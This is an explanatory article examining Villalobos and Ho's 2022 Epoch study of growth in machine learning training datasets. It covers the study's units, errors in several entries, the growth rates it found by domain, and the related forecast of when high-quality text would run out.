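# Villalobos and Ho's 2022 study of growth in machine learning training datasets

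## How did the study measure the size of a training dataset?

A machine learning model learns from examples, such as text, pictures or records of game play. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples better. The model's performance depends mostly on the algorithm, the amount of arithmetic used in training (training compute) and the amount of data. "Trends in training dataset sizes", which Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho had published by late September 2022, is about the amount of data. They estimated how much data each of over 200 notable models had learned from and fitted growth rates for six domains, of which language and vision were by far the best covered.

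Villalobos and Ho worked at Epoch, now Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends likely to shape the future and governance of AI. Epoch's researchers had already tracked two other inputs to machine learning that year. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covered the training compute of more than 120 models, and *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covered parameter counts. Data was harder to measure. Compute can be counted in arithmetic operations and model size in parameters, whatever the model is for, but no single unit fits a photograph, a sentence and a game of Go, so a good part of the work was deciding what to count.

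### Four candidate measures

Villalobos and Ho rejected file size in bytes as a measure because some kinds of data are very repetitive. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike, and so are neighbouring frames of a video. A 4K picture has several times as many pixels as an HD one but not nearly several times as much information, so a count in bytes would largely reflect resolution. Compressing the files first removes much of the repetition, but the result then depends on the compression scheme, and no scheme is neutral.

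Ideally, a measure of dataset size would capture how much information the data holds. Information theory has measures for this, but the authors judged them "seemingly infeasible". Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data, is impossible to compute in general. Entropy and mutual information are easier to work with in theory but often hard to estimate for a real dataset.

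Villalobos and Ho measured the size of a training dataset by the number of "unique data points" the model had "seen" by the end of training. The unit depends on the domain. It is an image in vision, a word in language and speech, and a timestep (one step of play) in games. For example, 8 hours of speech at 150 words a minute counts as 72,000 data points, and 300 game episodes of 20 timesteps each count as 6,000. The study also reports growth rates for recommendation systems and for drawing (models that generate images) but gives no unit for either. The units are presumably user ratings for recommendation and images for drawing.

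Counting images has the opposite flaw to counting bytes, because it ignores resolution. A 16×16 thumbnail has 256 pixels and a 4K frame has about 8.3 million, but each counts as one image. If the resolution of images in vision datasets rose over the years, the count understates how much visual information models were getting.

This also means that sizes in different domains can't be compared. Nobody has a way to convert images into words, so three billion images can't be called more or less data than a trillion words. Games are the oddest case. An agent that learns by playing produces its own data, so its timesteps measure how long it practised more than how much data anyone collected.

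Growth rates are less sensitive to the choice of unit than dataset sizes are. An exponential trend is a straight line when the logarithm of dataset size is plotted against time. Multiplying every size by the same constant *k* shifts every point by log *k* but doesn't change the slope. So if an English token is really 0.7 words rather than 0.75, the language trend hardly changes. Errors matter for the trend only if they affect some years more than others.

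### Converting what developers report

Developers seldom report their data in Epoch's units. For the conversions the study refers to a companion document, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, in which Epoch's researchers aimed only for the right order of magnitude. It is visibly a draft, with to-do notes in the text and question marks where the Korean speaking rate should be. Its main factors are these:

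| Language | Words per token | Words per gigabyte of text | Words per hour of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 200 million | 13,680 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1 | 167 million | 9,480 |
| German | 0.75 | 167 million | 10,740 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 200 million | 13,080 |
| Japanese | 1 | 111 million | 11,580 |
| Korean | 1 | 111 million | no figure |

A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, often a fragment of a word. The English factor of 0.75 words per token comes from OpenAI's rule of thumb for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and the German and Spanish factors are guesses based on the English one. Epoch's researchers preferred to count words because developers can split text into tokens differently. Older language models sometimes treated whole groups of words as single tokens, so comparing token counts across decades is nearly meaningless. Chinese and Japanese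 don't put spaces between words, so for those languages the researchers relied on dictionaries to identify words.

The conversion from gigabytes to words assumes one byte per English letter and five letters per word, which gives 200 million words per gigabyte. Counting the spaces between words would lower this to 167 million, a difference too small to matter here. At 200 million words per gigabyte, the 40 gigabytes of web text used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, come to 8 billion words.

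Villalobos and Ho are inconsistent about the unit for translation datasets. In their summary table, they give it as words in the input language. In the body of the text, they argue for sentence pairs, because a translation model takes in a sentence and its translation together as one example. The two units give very different sizes. For an influential 2014 translation model by Bahdanau and colleagues, Villalobos and Ho quote a corpus of 348 million words and then record 36 million sentence pairs. Epoch AI's later database seems to use words, since it lists that model (as RNNsearch-50*) at 350 million.

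The worst error concerns Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that Baidu published in 2015. Baidu reported 11,940 hours of English speech, which is about 163 million words at 228 words a minute, or 13,680 an hour. Epoch's researchers instead multiplied the hours by 820,800 and recorded 9.8 billion words, which is 60 times too many. The multiplier equals 228 × 60 × 60, so they converted minutes to hours twice. The speech section also converts 30 gigabytes of audio, at 16 hours per gigabyte, to 18 million words instead of about 6.6 million.

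A spreadsheet version of the model database also lists Deep Speech 2 at 9.8 billion, so the error was not limited to the worked example. It is less certain whether the published fit used that version. If it did, Deep Speech 2 was one of only 13 speech models, so its inflated figure could have shifted the trend line somewhat. Villalobos and Ho advised scepticism about the speech trend anyway because the sample was small. The error does not affect the language or vision figures.

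### Data available and data seen

Two words in the definition do most of the work: "unique" and "seen". Suppose a developer assembles a corpus from several sources, the *i*-th holding *n*ᵢ tokens, and training makes *e*ᵢ passes over it. (A full pass is called an epoch, no relation to the institute.) Three totals are then available:

- the corpus, Σ *n*ᵢ
- the tokens the model processes, Σ *n*ᵢ*e*ᵢ
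- the unique tokens it sees, Σ *n*ᵢ × min(1, *e*ᵢ)

The study measured dataset size as the number of unique data points a model was trained on. For older models, this is usually about the same as the size of the whole dataset, because they were trained on all of a small dataset many times. ImageNet models, for example, were trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Developers of large language models often collect more text than they have the compute to use, so those models are trained on only part of the corpus.

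GPT-3 is a good test. In *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, Epoch's researchers added up its sources to 499 billion tokens and converted them to 374 billion words. But Brown and colleagues, in the GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also reported how many passes the training made over each source:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Passes | Unique tokens seen (billions) |
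|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl (web pages) | 410 | 0.44 | 180 |
| WebText2 (web pages) | 19 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books1 | 12 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Books2 | 55 | 0.43 | 24 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Total | 499 | | 238 |

GPT-3's training used less than half of the web crawl. By the study's own definition, GPT-3's dataset size is therefore about 238 billion tokens, or 179 billion words, a little under half of what Epoch recorded.

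A compute estimate can reveal this kind of overcount without a breakdown by source. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide approximates a language model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs. The 6 comes from about 2 operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and about 4 in the backward pass. Examples times epochs is the number of tokens processed, and the number of unique tokens used in training cannot exceed it. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which gives 295 billion tokens processed, so a dataset size of 499 billion tokens is too high.

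The same check goes much worse for the largest language entry in the study, FLAN, a 2021 Google model listed at 1.87 trillion words. Google made FLAN by further training a general language model with 137 billion parameters to follow instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei et al., 2021), which introduced FLAN, reported a corpus of 2.49 trillion tokens for that base model. At 0.75 words per token, that is 1.87 trillion words, so the entry is almost certainly the size of the corpus.

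The number of words FLAN's base model processed in training can be estimated from LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, which belongs to the same family and has the same 137 billion parameters. Epoch AI puts LaMDA's training compute at 3.6 × 10²³ operations in its table of language models. Dividing by 6 × 137 billion gives about 440 billion tokens, or 330 billion words. If FLAN's base model had about the same amount of training, the recorded figure of 1.87 trillion words is at least 5.7 times too high. The compute figure is for LaMDA, not FLAN, but the two models' training would have to differ enormously for the recorded figure to be right. The recorded figure also matters for forecasting, because it sets the top of the range from which a forecast might start.

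Epoch's researchers wrote in the companion document that they were partly interested in the cost of acquiring data. They ignored data augmentation, the practice of rotating or resizing images to get more examples, because it adds almost nothing to that cost. An interest in acquisition cost is also a reason to count everything the developer gathered, including the half of GPT-3's corpus that went unused, but that is a different quantity from the one the study defines. Counting the corpus for some models and the text seen for others is worse than using either measure throughout. Because the overcount appears mainly in recent, very large language models, it can bias the trend.

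### Which models went in

The field produces far too many papers to count them all, so Villalobos and Ho admitted a model only if it met at least one of these conditions:

- its paper had more than 1,000 citations
- it advanced the state of the art
- it was of indisputable historical importance
- someone had deployed it in an important context

The six domains account for 180 models: 79 in language, 55 in vision, 13 in speech, 12 in games, 11 in recommendation and 10 in drawing.

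Because of these criteria, the study covers prominent models rather than the largest datasets or typical practice. A model can be notable for a clever architecture and use very little data. Citations also take years to build up, so the first criterion works poorly for recent models. In their work on training compute, which used the same database and nearly the same criteria, Epoch's researchers said they resorted to subjective selection for models from 2020 onward. The same difficulty must have applied to this study, in which the largest language datasets date from 2020 to 2022.

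### What became of the definition

Epoch AI continued to use the study's measure in its database. The early 2024 version of its *Epoch Database Guide* has the same table of units as the companion document, including words in the input language for translation, and the same rule that repeats do not count. However, the guide is ambiguous about whether dataset size means the whole corpus or the text the model saw in training. Its list of fields defines dataset size as the number of data points "in the training dataset", while its section on measurement refers to data points "used as training examples". For GPT-3, the first reading gives 499 billion tokens and the second gives 238 billion.

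Epoch AI revised the documentation on 19 June 2024, particularly the sections on estimating compute, parameters and dataset sizes, according to its *Changelog*. The revision also defined each confidence label by a 90% interval. A "confident" entry should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within about 31. Of the errors above, GPT-3's overcount by a factor of 2.1 would fall within the "confident" range, FLAN's would require the "likely" range, and Deep Speech 2's factor of 60 would fall outside all three.

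In practice, the unit for language data has shifted from words towards tokens. Epoch AI still describes the largest language datasets in words, on a page whose table runs to August 2025. But the table lists Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, at 2.0 trillion data points, and the worked example in Epoch AI's *Records* documentation gives the same model 2 trillion tokens. GPT-2's count has risen from 8 billion to 11 billion, which is 8 billion words converted to tokens. GPT-3 remains at 370 billion, the old figure in words for the whole corpus, and LaMDA is at 1.6 trillion, several times what its compute allows. The mixture of units alone does limited harm, since switching from words to tokens raises a count only once, by a third, but it makes small differences between rows unreliable.

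Most people who encounter the measure probably find it through Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends and takes this series from Epoch AI. Its page *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains uniqueness well. If a learner studies 100 different photographs of birds, the dataset size is 100, however often the learner goes back over them. The page is inconsistent about units, giving words as the unit for language in the chart's description but individual tokens for models that predict the next word in the explanation above it. By late November 2026, the chart's address led to a combined chart, *Notable AI models* (2026), where readers can switch between training compute, parameters and training data.

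## How fast did the study find that datasets were growing?

Villalobos and Ho estimated that the training datasets of notable language models had grown by about 66% a year and those of vision models by about 23% a year. For each domain, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size:

log₁₀ *D* = *a* + *bt*

Here *D* is the dataset size of a model published at time *t*, in years. The slope *b* is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. Dataset size grows by a factor of 10^*b* each year and doubles about every 3.6/*b* months (12 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3.6). At a slope of 0.22 OOM a year, it grows by a factor of 1.66 each year and doubles about every 16 months.

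The table gives the study's results, with the slopes converted to yearly factors and doubling times.

| Domain | Smallest to largest dataset (data points) | Slope (OOM a year) | 95% interval | Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 to 2 trillion | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 1.66 | 16 | 79 |
| Vision | 2,000 to 3 billion | 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 1.23 | 40 | 55 |
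| Speech | 900 to 3 trillion | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 1.62 | 17 | 13 |
| Games | 700,000 to 400 billion | 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.15 | 1.23 | 40 | 12 |
| Recommendation | 100 million to 10 billion | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.47 | 1.12 | 72 | 11 |
| Drawing | 60,000 to 4 billion | 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.64 | 2.69 | 8 | 10 |

The table leaves out at least 20 of the models in the study's database. They probably belong to domains with too few systems to fit a trend. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, for example, also covered driving, robotics and multimodal systems.

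Villalobos and Ho don't explain how they calculated the 95% intervals, but they probably used a bootstrap, as Epoch's researchers had done for training compute. In a bootstrap, researchers draw many random samples from their data, refit the line to each and report the range that holds the middle 95% of slopes. The lopsided intervals in the table fit this guess, because the textbook formula would put the estimate at the centre of each interval. A bootstrap interval accounts for chance in which models entered the sample, but not for bias in the whole sample or a change in the growth rate partway through.

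The study gives the language slope as 0.22 in its table, 0.23 in its text and 0.2 in its summary. All three are well inside the interval, but over ten years they imply growth by factors of 158, 200 and 100 respectively. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) restated the trends as doubling times of 15.8 months for language (interval 11.2 to 20.9) and 41.5 months for vision (30.4 to 48.3), equivalent to slopes of 0.23 and 0.087. They dropped the other four domains for lack of data.

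### Language

Language datasets grew by 0.22 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, which adds up to about 7 OOM, or a factor of ten million, between 1990 and 2022. This trend describes a typical notable model, and individual models can lie very far from it. In Epoch AI's later table of language models, Stanford's RNTN and the large version of Google's Word2Vec both date from October 2013, but RNTN was trained on 160,000 words and Word2Vec on 33 billion. That difference of 5.3 OOM equals about 24 years of growth at the trend rate.

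Until 2014, some notable models were trained on very little text. Deep Belief Networks, an early kind of deep neural network, used fewer than 200,000 words, for example. After 2016, virtually every notable language model in Villalobos and Ho's sample used more than 100 million. They found the disappearance of small datasets remarkable and suggested that newer architectures such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, had made it possible to train on much more data.

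The later table doesn't suggest that small datasets disappeared. Of its nearly 70 entries from 2017 to 2020, about 20 used 2 million words or fewer. Most of these came from researchers competing on two small standard benchmarks, Penn Treebank (about 930,000 words) and WikiText-2 (2 million). Such models can qualify as notable by advancing the state of the art on a benchmark, however little data they use. The 2022 sample seems to have contained few of them. Very large datasets did become common alongside the small ones.

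### Vision

About a third of the study's vision models from 1998 to 2016 used either MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Many points therefore lie in two horizontal rows, and the slope of the fitted line mostly reflects how long the field took to move from MNIST to ImageNet. ImageNet is 21 times as large as MNIST, a difference of 1.33 OOM. That increase, spread over the 14 years from 1998 to the 2012 edition of ImageNet, averages 0.095 OOM a year, almost exactly the fitted slope.

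From around 2016, a few far larger datasets appeared. The largest, JFT-3B, is a Google collection of 3 billion images, about 2,300 times the size of ImageNet. At the trend rate of 0.09 OOM a year, that much growth would have taken 37 years. Villalobos and Ho give a slope of 0.11 OOM a year for the period before these datasets appeared, so the new datasets were too few to raise the overall slope. They thought it was too early to say whether growth would be faster from then on. A few weeks later, Villalobos and colleagues wrote more bluntly that the historical trend in vision had stopped in the past four years.

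The sample has almost no image datasets with between 1 million and 100 million images. Villalobos and Ho found this puzzling and attributed it to the small number of models. A change in how developers obtained images may explain the gap better. People labelled ImageNet by hand, which is slow and expensive, whereas companies could gather much larger collections from the web with captions or automatic labels. A developer who switched methods had little reason to stop at 10 million images. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN, which both learned from captioned web images, are listed at 400 million and 1.6 billion images in Epoch AI's table. If so, a smooth exponential is a poor description of how image datasets grew.

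### The other four domains

Villalobos and Ho called their conclusions for speech, games, recommendation and drawing extremely uncertain. Each of these domains has 10 to 13 systems, so one bad entry can noticeably change the slope, and the speech data almost certainly contains a bad entry.

The largest speech dataset in the study is 3 trillion words. At Epoch's rate of 13,680 English words an hour, that would be 219 million hours of audio. By comparison, Deep Speech 2 used 11,940 hours. The factor-of-60 error that inflated the Deep Speech 2 entry can't explain the 3 trillion figure, since dividing by 60 still leaves 3.7 million hours.

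The entry may count audio samples instead of words. Facebook researchers published the speech model wav2vec 2.0 in 2020, and *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* cites it. The model was trained on about 53,000 hours of recordings at 16,000 samples per second, which comes to 3.05 trillion samples (53,000 × 3,600 × 16,000). Villalobos and Ho don't name the model behind their figure, so the match could be a coincidence. The same recordings would contain about 725 million words, which is 3.6 OOM lower.

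By a rough calculation, if 13 models were spread evenly over 30 years, lowering the dataset size of the most recent one by 3.6 OOM would cut the slope by about 0.05, from 0.21 to 0.16. Correcting the FLAN entry in a language sample of 79 evenly spread models would change the slope by less than 0.01.

Most of the recommendation models competed for the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009 to predict how users would rate films. Netflix gave every team the same set of roughly 100 million ratings. These models therefore have nearly the same date and the same dataset size, so the few remaining models determine the slope almost entirely. The interval runs from no growth to nearly tripling each year.

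For games, the interval of 0.08 to 0.15 looks surprisingly narrow. Epoch's researchers had found no consistent trend in the training compute of 13 game-playing systems, where the interval ran from 0.0 to 1.1 OOM a year. They suggested that different games might be different domains. Timesteps are also hard to compare, because algorithms differ greatly in how much they learn from each one. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* points out that some methods discard their experience after a single update, while others store it and learn from it repeatedly. A rise in timesteps can therefore reflect a switch to an algorithm that learns less from each one.

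Drawing has the fastest estimated growth, but the estimate is based on the fewest systems, and the interval for its doubling time runs from 6 to 21 months. The smallest dataset, at 60,000 images, is presumably MNIST, so part of the growth probably reflects a young field moving from test problems to pictures from the web.

### Did growth change around 2014?

Villalobos and Ho saw signs of a transition in language, vision and speech around 2014 to 2015, after which datasets appeared that were orders of magnitude larger than before. They wrote that the transition might be an artefact of the small sample, and they were not confident that language datasets had grown faster since 2014. They didn't publish separate slopes for the years before and after.

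Extrapolations of the trend depend heavily on whether the change was real. Suppose language datasets grew by 0.15 OOM a year until 2014, for a total of 3.6 OOM since 1990. To reach 7 OOM by 2022, they must then have grown by 3.4 OOM in eight years, or 0.43 OOM a year, doubling every 8.5 months. The single line would match neither the slow growth before 2014 nor the faster growth after it. Over the next five years, its slope of 0.22 OOM a year predicts growth by a factor of 13, while the recent rate would give a factor of 130.

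A one-off jump would cause the opposite error. Steady growth of 0.15 OOM a year, plus a jump of 2.2 OOM around 2014, also adds up to 7 OOM by 2022, but a slope of 0.22 OOM a year would then be too high for the years after the jump. The average can also rise without any change in the largest datasets if small ones drop out of the sample.

The later table suggests that the largest language datasets didn't jump in 2014 or 2015. The record went from 850 million words in late 2011 to 33 billion in October 2013, 390 billion in September 2016 and about a trillion in October 2020. The largest datasets were already growing very fast before the supposed break, and they grew more slowly from 2016 to 2020. However, these records depend on a few entries, and Epoch's counts for large models are sometimes too high.

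The evidence for a break in training compute is stronger. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that compute grew by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before 2010 and 0.7 from 2010 to 2022, and its doubling time fell from 21 months to under 6. The fits used 19 models for the first period and 98 for the second, and the intervals around the two growth rates don't overlap. Starting the second period in 2012 barely changed the result. Growth in compute sped up without a visible jump in its level, four or five years before the possible break in dataset growth.

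A second change in compute came closer to the possible break in data growth. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend. Compute for these large models then doubled about every 10 months, more slowly than for other models. The changes in compute and data could plausibly share a cause, since a company with money for more compute could also gather more data. But Epoch's researchers first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. They said they weren't confident in the distinction, so it only weakly supports a break in data at the same date.

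Epoch's work on compute also shows how much an estimated growth rate can depend on the period covered and on combining two groups of models. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated from 15 systems that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch's researchers fitted 31 models from about the same period and got 3.7 months. The doubling time was 4.5 months without the seven large-scale models, and 5.7 months with all models up to early 2022. Villalobos and Ho's language trend covers 79 models over three decades, and they offer no comparable checks.

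### How selection affects the slope

The sample includes only well-known models with enough published information to estimate how much data they were trained on. Like counting errors, this selection distorts the estimated growth rate only if its effect changed over time.

The reason models enter the sample may well have changed over time. Older models are included because their ideas proved influential, often with tiny datasets, while recent models may attract attention because of their size. That would make the estimated growth too fast. Selecting models that set benchmark records has the opposite effect, particularly in vision. A researcher who sets a record on ImageNet normally trains on ImageNet, so the dataset size is fixed, and a sample full of such records shows little growth even if companies are training on far more images elsewhere.

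Missing information probably also lowers the estimated growth rate. In their work on compute, Epoch's researchers warned that they had less data on closed commercial systems than on published research. If companies with the largest datasets were more likely to keep them secret, the trend line is too low for recent years. Epoch AI's database has since grown to over 3,600 models, but this doesn't remove the bias, because its coverage still depends on what developers make public.

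## How did the growth rates become a forecast of when data would run out?

In October 2022 Villalobos, Ho and four co-authors posted the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, which compared the growth of training datasets with estimates of how much text and how many images exist. Earlier that year the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had argued in the essay *chinchilla's wild implications* that data would soon hold language models back. According to Villalobos and colleagues, nostalgebraist estimated that there was too little high-quality text to train a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had described in March. The estimate did not include a date when the text would run out.

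To forecast when data would run out, Villalobos and colleagues needed to project both demand and supply. For demand, they used the dataset study's definition of dataset size, its doubling times (15.8 months for language and 41.5 for vision), and the largest datasets it had recorded (2 trillion words and 3 billion images).

### Two projections of demand

The first projection continues the historical trend. If the largest dataset holds *D*₀ data points at time *t*₀ and the doubling time is *T*, then

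*D*(*t*) = *D*₀ × 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/*T*)

For language, this growth rate is 0.229 orders of magnitude a year. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) did not fully trust the trend because an abnormally large rise in training compute had supported it over the previous decade, as they explained in *Will we run out of ML data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the forecast. Training on more data takes more compute, and hardware and money limit how much compute a developer can use.

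The second projection therefore starts from compute and estimates how much data would make the best use of it, using a result from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that, as compute grows, model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. The usual rule of thumb, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

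For *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the rule means *N* = *D*/20. Substituting this into the usual compute estimate, *C* = 6*ND*, gives *C* = 6*D*²/20, and so

*D* = √(20*C*/6)

For Chinchilla's budget of about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, the calculation gives 1.39 × 10¹² tokens, which agrees with the 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used. This only checks the algebra, because the calculation assumes Chinchilla's own ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

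For future compute, Villalobos and colleagues cited Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*. In its simulations, compute doubles about every 6 months at first, and growth gradually slows towards the historical pace of doubling about every 20 months. Because data grows with the square root of compute, it takes twice as long to double, so its doubling time starts at about 12 months and lengthens towards 40. This data projection should therefore start out a little faster than the historical one and later fall behind it. The median compute for the largest model is 10^25.9 operations in 2025 and 10^28.67 in 2030. At 0.75 words per token, the formula above gives about 12 trillion words for 2025 and 300 trillion for 2030.

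### How much data was there?

For language as a whole, Villalobos and colleagues built five rough models of the data stock and combined them:

| Basis of the estimate | Median (trillion words) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 96 | 45 to 284 |
| Indexed websites | 221 | 52 to 6,530 |
| Popular platforms | 441 | 121 to 1,460 |
| Everything internet users write | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 |
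| All digitally recorded speech | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 |
| Combined | 741 | 69 to 71,300 |

Each model multiplies guesses together. The internet-users model, for example, multiplies the number of people online by 10,000 to 100,000 words a year each. Villalobos and Ho said that the top of the combined range came from the two models they trusted least. They estimated that a single rich company such as Google could very likely get 100 trillion words, that all the technology companies together held 1,000 trillion, and that humanity could gather 10,000 trillion by recording every text message, phone call and video meeting.

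Villalobos and Ho projected that the stock of text would grow by about 7% a year at first, slowing to 1% by 2100. Growth slows in their projection because they assumed that each internet user produces a constant amount of text, so the amount of new text depends on how many people are online. They tested the shape of this curve on Reddit submissions, and it fit better than a plain exponential or an S-curve.

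Developers didn't train on just any text, however, so there is a second estimate for "high-quality" language data. Here the authors looked at three collections in use at the time: The Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the training data of Google's PaLM. About half of each was scraped user-generated content, mostly filtered web pages, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. Villalobos and colleagues then estimated three of these components directly:

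- digitised books, at 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words
- scientific papers, at 0.6 to 1 trillion
- public code, at 0.32 to 4.2 trillion

They inferred the amount of good web text instead of measuring it. They assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30% to 50% of a larger high-quality dataset, as in existing datasets, and scaled up the combined size of these sources. The midpoints of the three sources' ranges add up to 4.3 trillion words, or 3 trillion with geometric midpoints. Dividing by 0.4, the middle of the assumed share, gives 7.5 to 10.7 trillion. The published median is 9 trillion, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion, and the forecast has the total growing at 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy.

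The image estimate contains an obvious mistake, because its printed median of 4.36 trillion images lies below its printed 90% interval of 8.11 to 23 trillion. It combines an estimate from social media platforms, with a median of 9.48 trillion, and an outside estimate, with a median of 1.28 trillion. The lower bound should probably be 0.811 trillion, since the outside estimate's whole interval lies below 8.11 trillion. Villalobos and Ho had spent less time on images and advised readers to treat those stocks as lower bounds.

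### The exhaustion dates

The authors defined exhaustion as the point where the projected training dataset becomes as large as the stock. A single model would then be using everything, and from there its dataset could grow only as fast as the stock does. They calculated a probability for each year and reported these medians and 90% intervals:

| Data stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
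|---|---|---|
| High-quality language | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.8) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| All language ("low-quality") | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The abstract turned the first row into a warning that high-quality language data would be exhausted soon, "likely before 2026". This was the striking result, and it is simple enough to check by hand. If the stock is *S*₀ at the start and grows by *s* OOM a year while the dataset grows by *b*, the two lines meet at

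*t* = *t*₀ + log₁₀(*S*₀/*D*₀) / (*b* − *s*)

For high-quality text, the initial stock *S*₀ is 9 trillion words. The stock grows by *s* = 0.017 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 4%, while datasets grow by *b* = 0.229 OOM a year. A dataset that starts at 2 trillion words is 0.65 OOM smaller than the stock. The gap shrinks by 0.212 OOM a year, so the dataset would be as large as the stock after 3.1 years.

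But 3.1 years from when? The paper says that datasets contained up to 2 trillion words "as of October 2022" and does not state where its projection begins. The record belonged to FLAN, which *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* had introduced in September 2021. There is also a case for not using FLAN at all, since its entry is almost certainly an overcount. Hoffmann and colleagues list the related LaMDA at only 168 billion training tokens. That would leave Chinchilla, at about 1.05 trillion words, as a better candidate for the largest dataset of the time. The three starting points give these dates, none of which appears in the paper:

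| Starting dataset | Words (trillions) | Starting date | Calculated exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, from its publication | 2 | September 2021 | 2024.8 |
| FLAN's size, from the forecast's publication | 2 | October 2022 | 2025.9 |
| Chinchilla, from its publication | 1.05 | March 2022 | 2026.7 |

The first date is close to the published 2024.5. The other two are later than the whole published interval, so a choice that the paper doesn't discuss affects the forecast more than all the uncertainty it reports. The interval also looks too narrow given the uncertainty in its inputs. Varying the stock alone from 4.6 to 17 trillion words, with growth and the FLAN starting point fixed, moves the date from 2023.4 to 2026.1.

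The other historical dates are harder to reproduce. For all language data, the same calculation from September 2021 gives 2034.6, against a published 2032.4. For images, the published median is 2046, but at a doubling time of 41.5 months, 3 billion images would take 36 years to become 4.36 trillion, which gives a date of about 2059 even if the stock of images stopped growing. All three published dates are earlier than those calculated from the printed figures, which suggests that the simulations used faster growth than the printed doubling times, perhaps to allow for the few very large image datasets that had appeared since 2016.

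For low-quality language, the median compute projection in *Projecting compute trends* implies that datasets would overtake the combined stock around 2034, not 2040.5. Villalobos and colleagues cite that work but may have assumed slower growth in compute. A footnote mentions spending of up to 1% of GDP, which could be a cap.

### A typical slope and a record dataset

The forecast applies the growth rate of a typical notable model's dataset to the single largest dataset. This is valid if the spread around the trend stays the same, because the largest datasets then grow as fast as typical ones. If a few companies pull further ahead of the rest, the largest datasets grow faster than typical ones.

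The record-setting datasets in Epoch AI's later table of language models don't settle which rate was right. The size of the largest dataset grew by about 0.35 orders of magnitude a year from late 2011 to October 2020, but by only 0.10 a year from September 2016 to October 2020. If growth is again projected from FLAN's publication, high-quality text runs out in 2023.7 at the faster rate and in 2029.6 at the slower one. So few datasets set records that neither rate deserves much confidence, and neither does an exhaustion date given to a tenth of a year.

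### What counted as high quality

The definition of high-quality data is a more serious weakness. The authors justified theirs on the grounds that the sources they counted had all passed some filter, such as peer review, editing or readers' votes. In practice, though, they treated as high quality whatever developers put into their datasets in 2022, in roughly the proportions used then. Developers chose that mix when data was plentiful. Common Crawl alone held an estimated 96 trillion words, so a filter that kept a tenth of it would yield more than the entire high-quality stock. A company that ran short of books could use more of the web. The exhaustion date in the first row is better read as the date by which developers would have to change their mix of sources.

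The authors listed better ways of extracting good text from poor sources among the things that could prove them wrong. By April 2024 they had become less sure how important it was to train only on high-quality data, and so were more optimistic, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024). A revised forecast followed that year.

### Scaling laws, efficiency and synthetic data

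Villalobos and colleagues also warned that the scaling laws could be wrong, as earlier ones had been, and that there might be ways of scaling that use less data. In a footnote, they got the direction of the earlier correction backwards. They wrote that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 using five times as much data for each tenfold increase in compute, and that Hoffmann and colleagues had lowered this to three times. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 1.8 times as much data and a model 5.5 times as large. The 2022 correction therefore raised the demand for data, so it gives no reason to expect that the next correction will lower it.

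The square-root rule has held up fairly well. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent on compute in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Epoch AI's researchers tried to replicate the third estimate and reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that it was inconsistent with the other two and fitted the data badly. The faulty fit matters little for the forecast, which needs only the square root. It matters more for nostalgebraist's essay, which Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* page lists among the works that used it. A bigger limitation is that the rule ignores the cost of running a model. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* describes developers deliberately training small models on far more data because they are cheaper to run, which would make data run out sooner.

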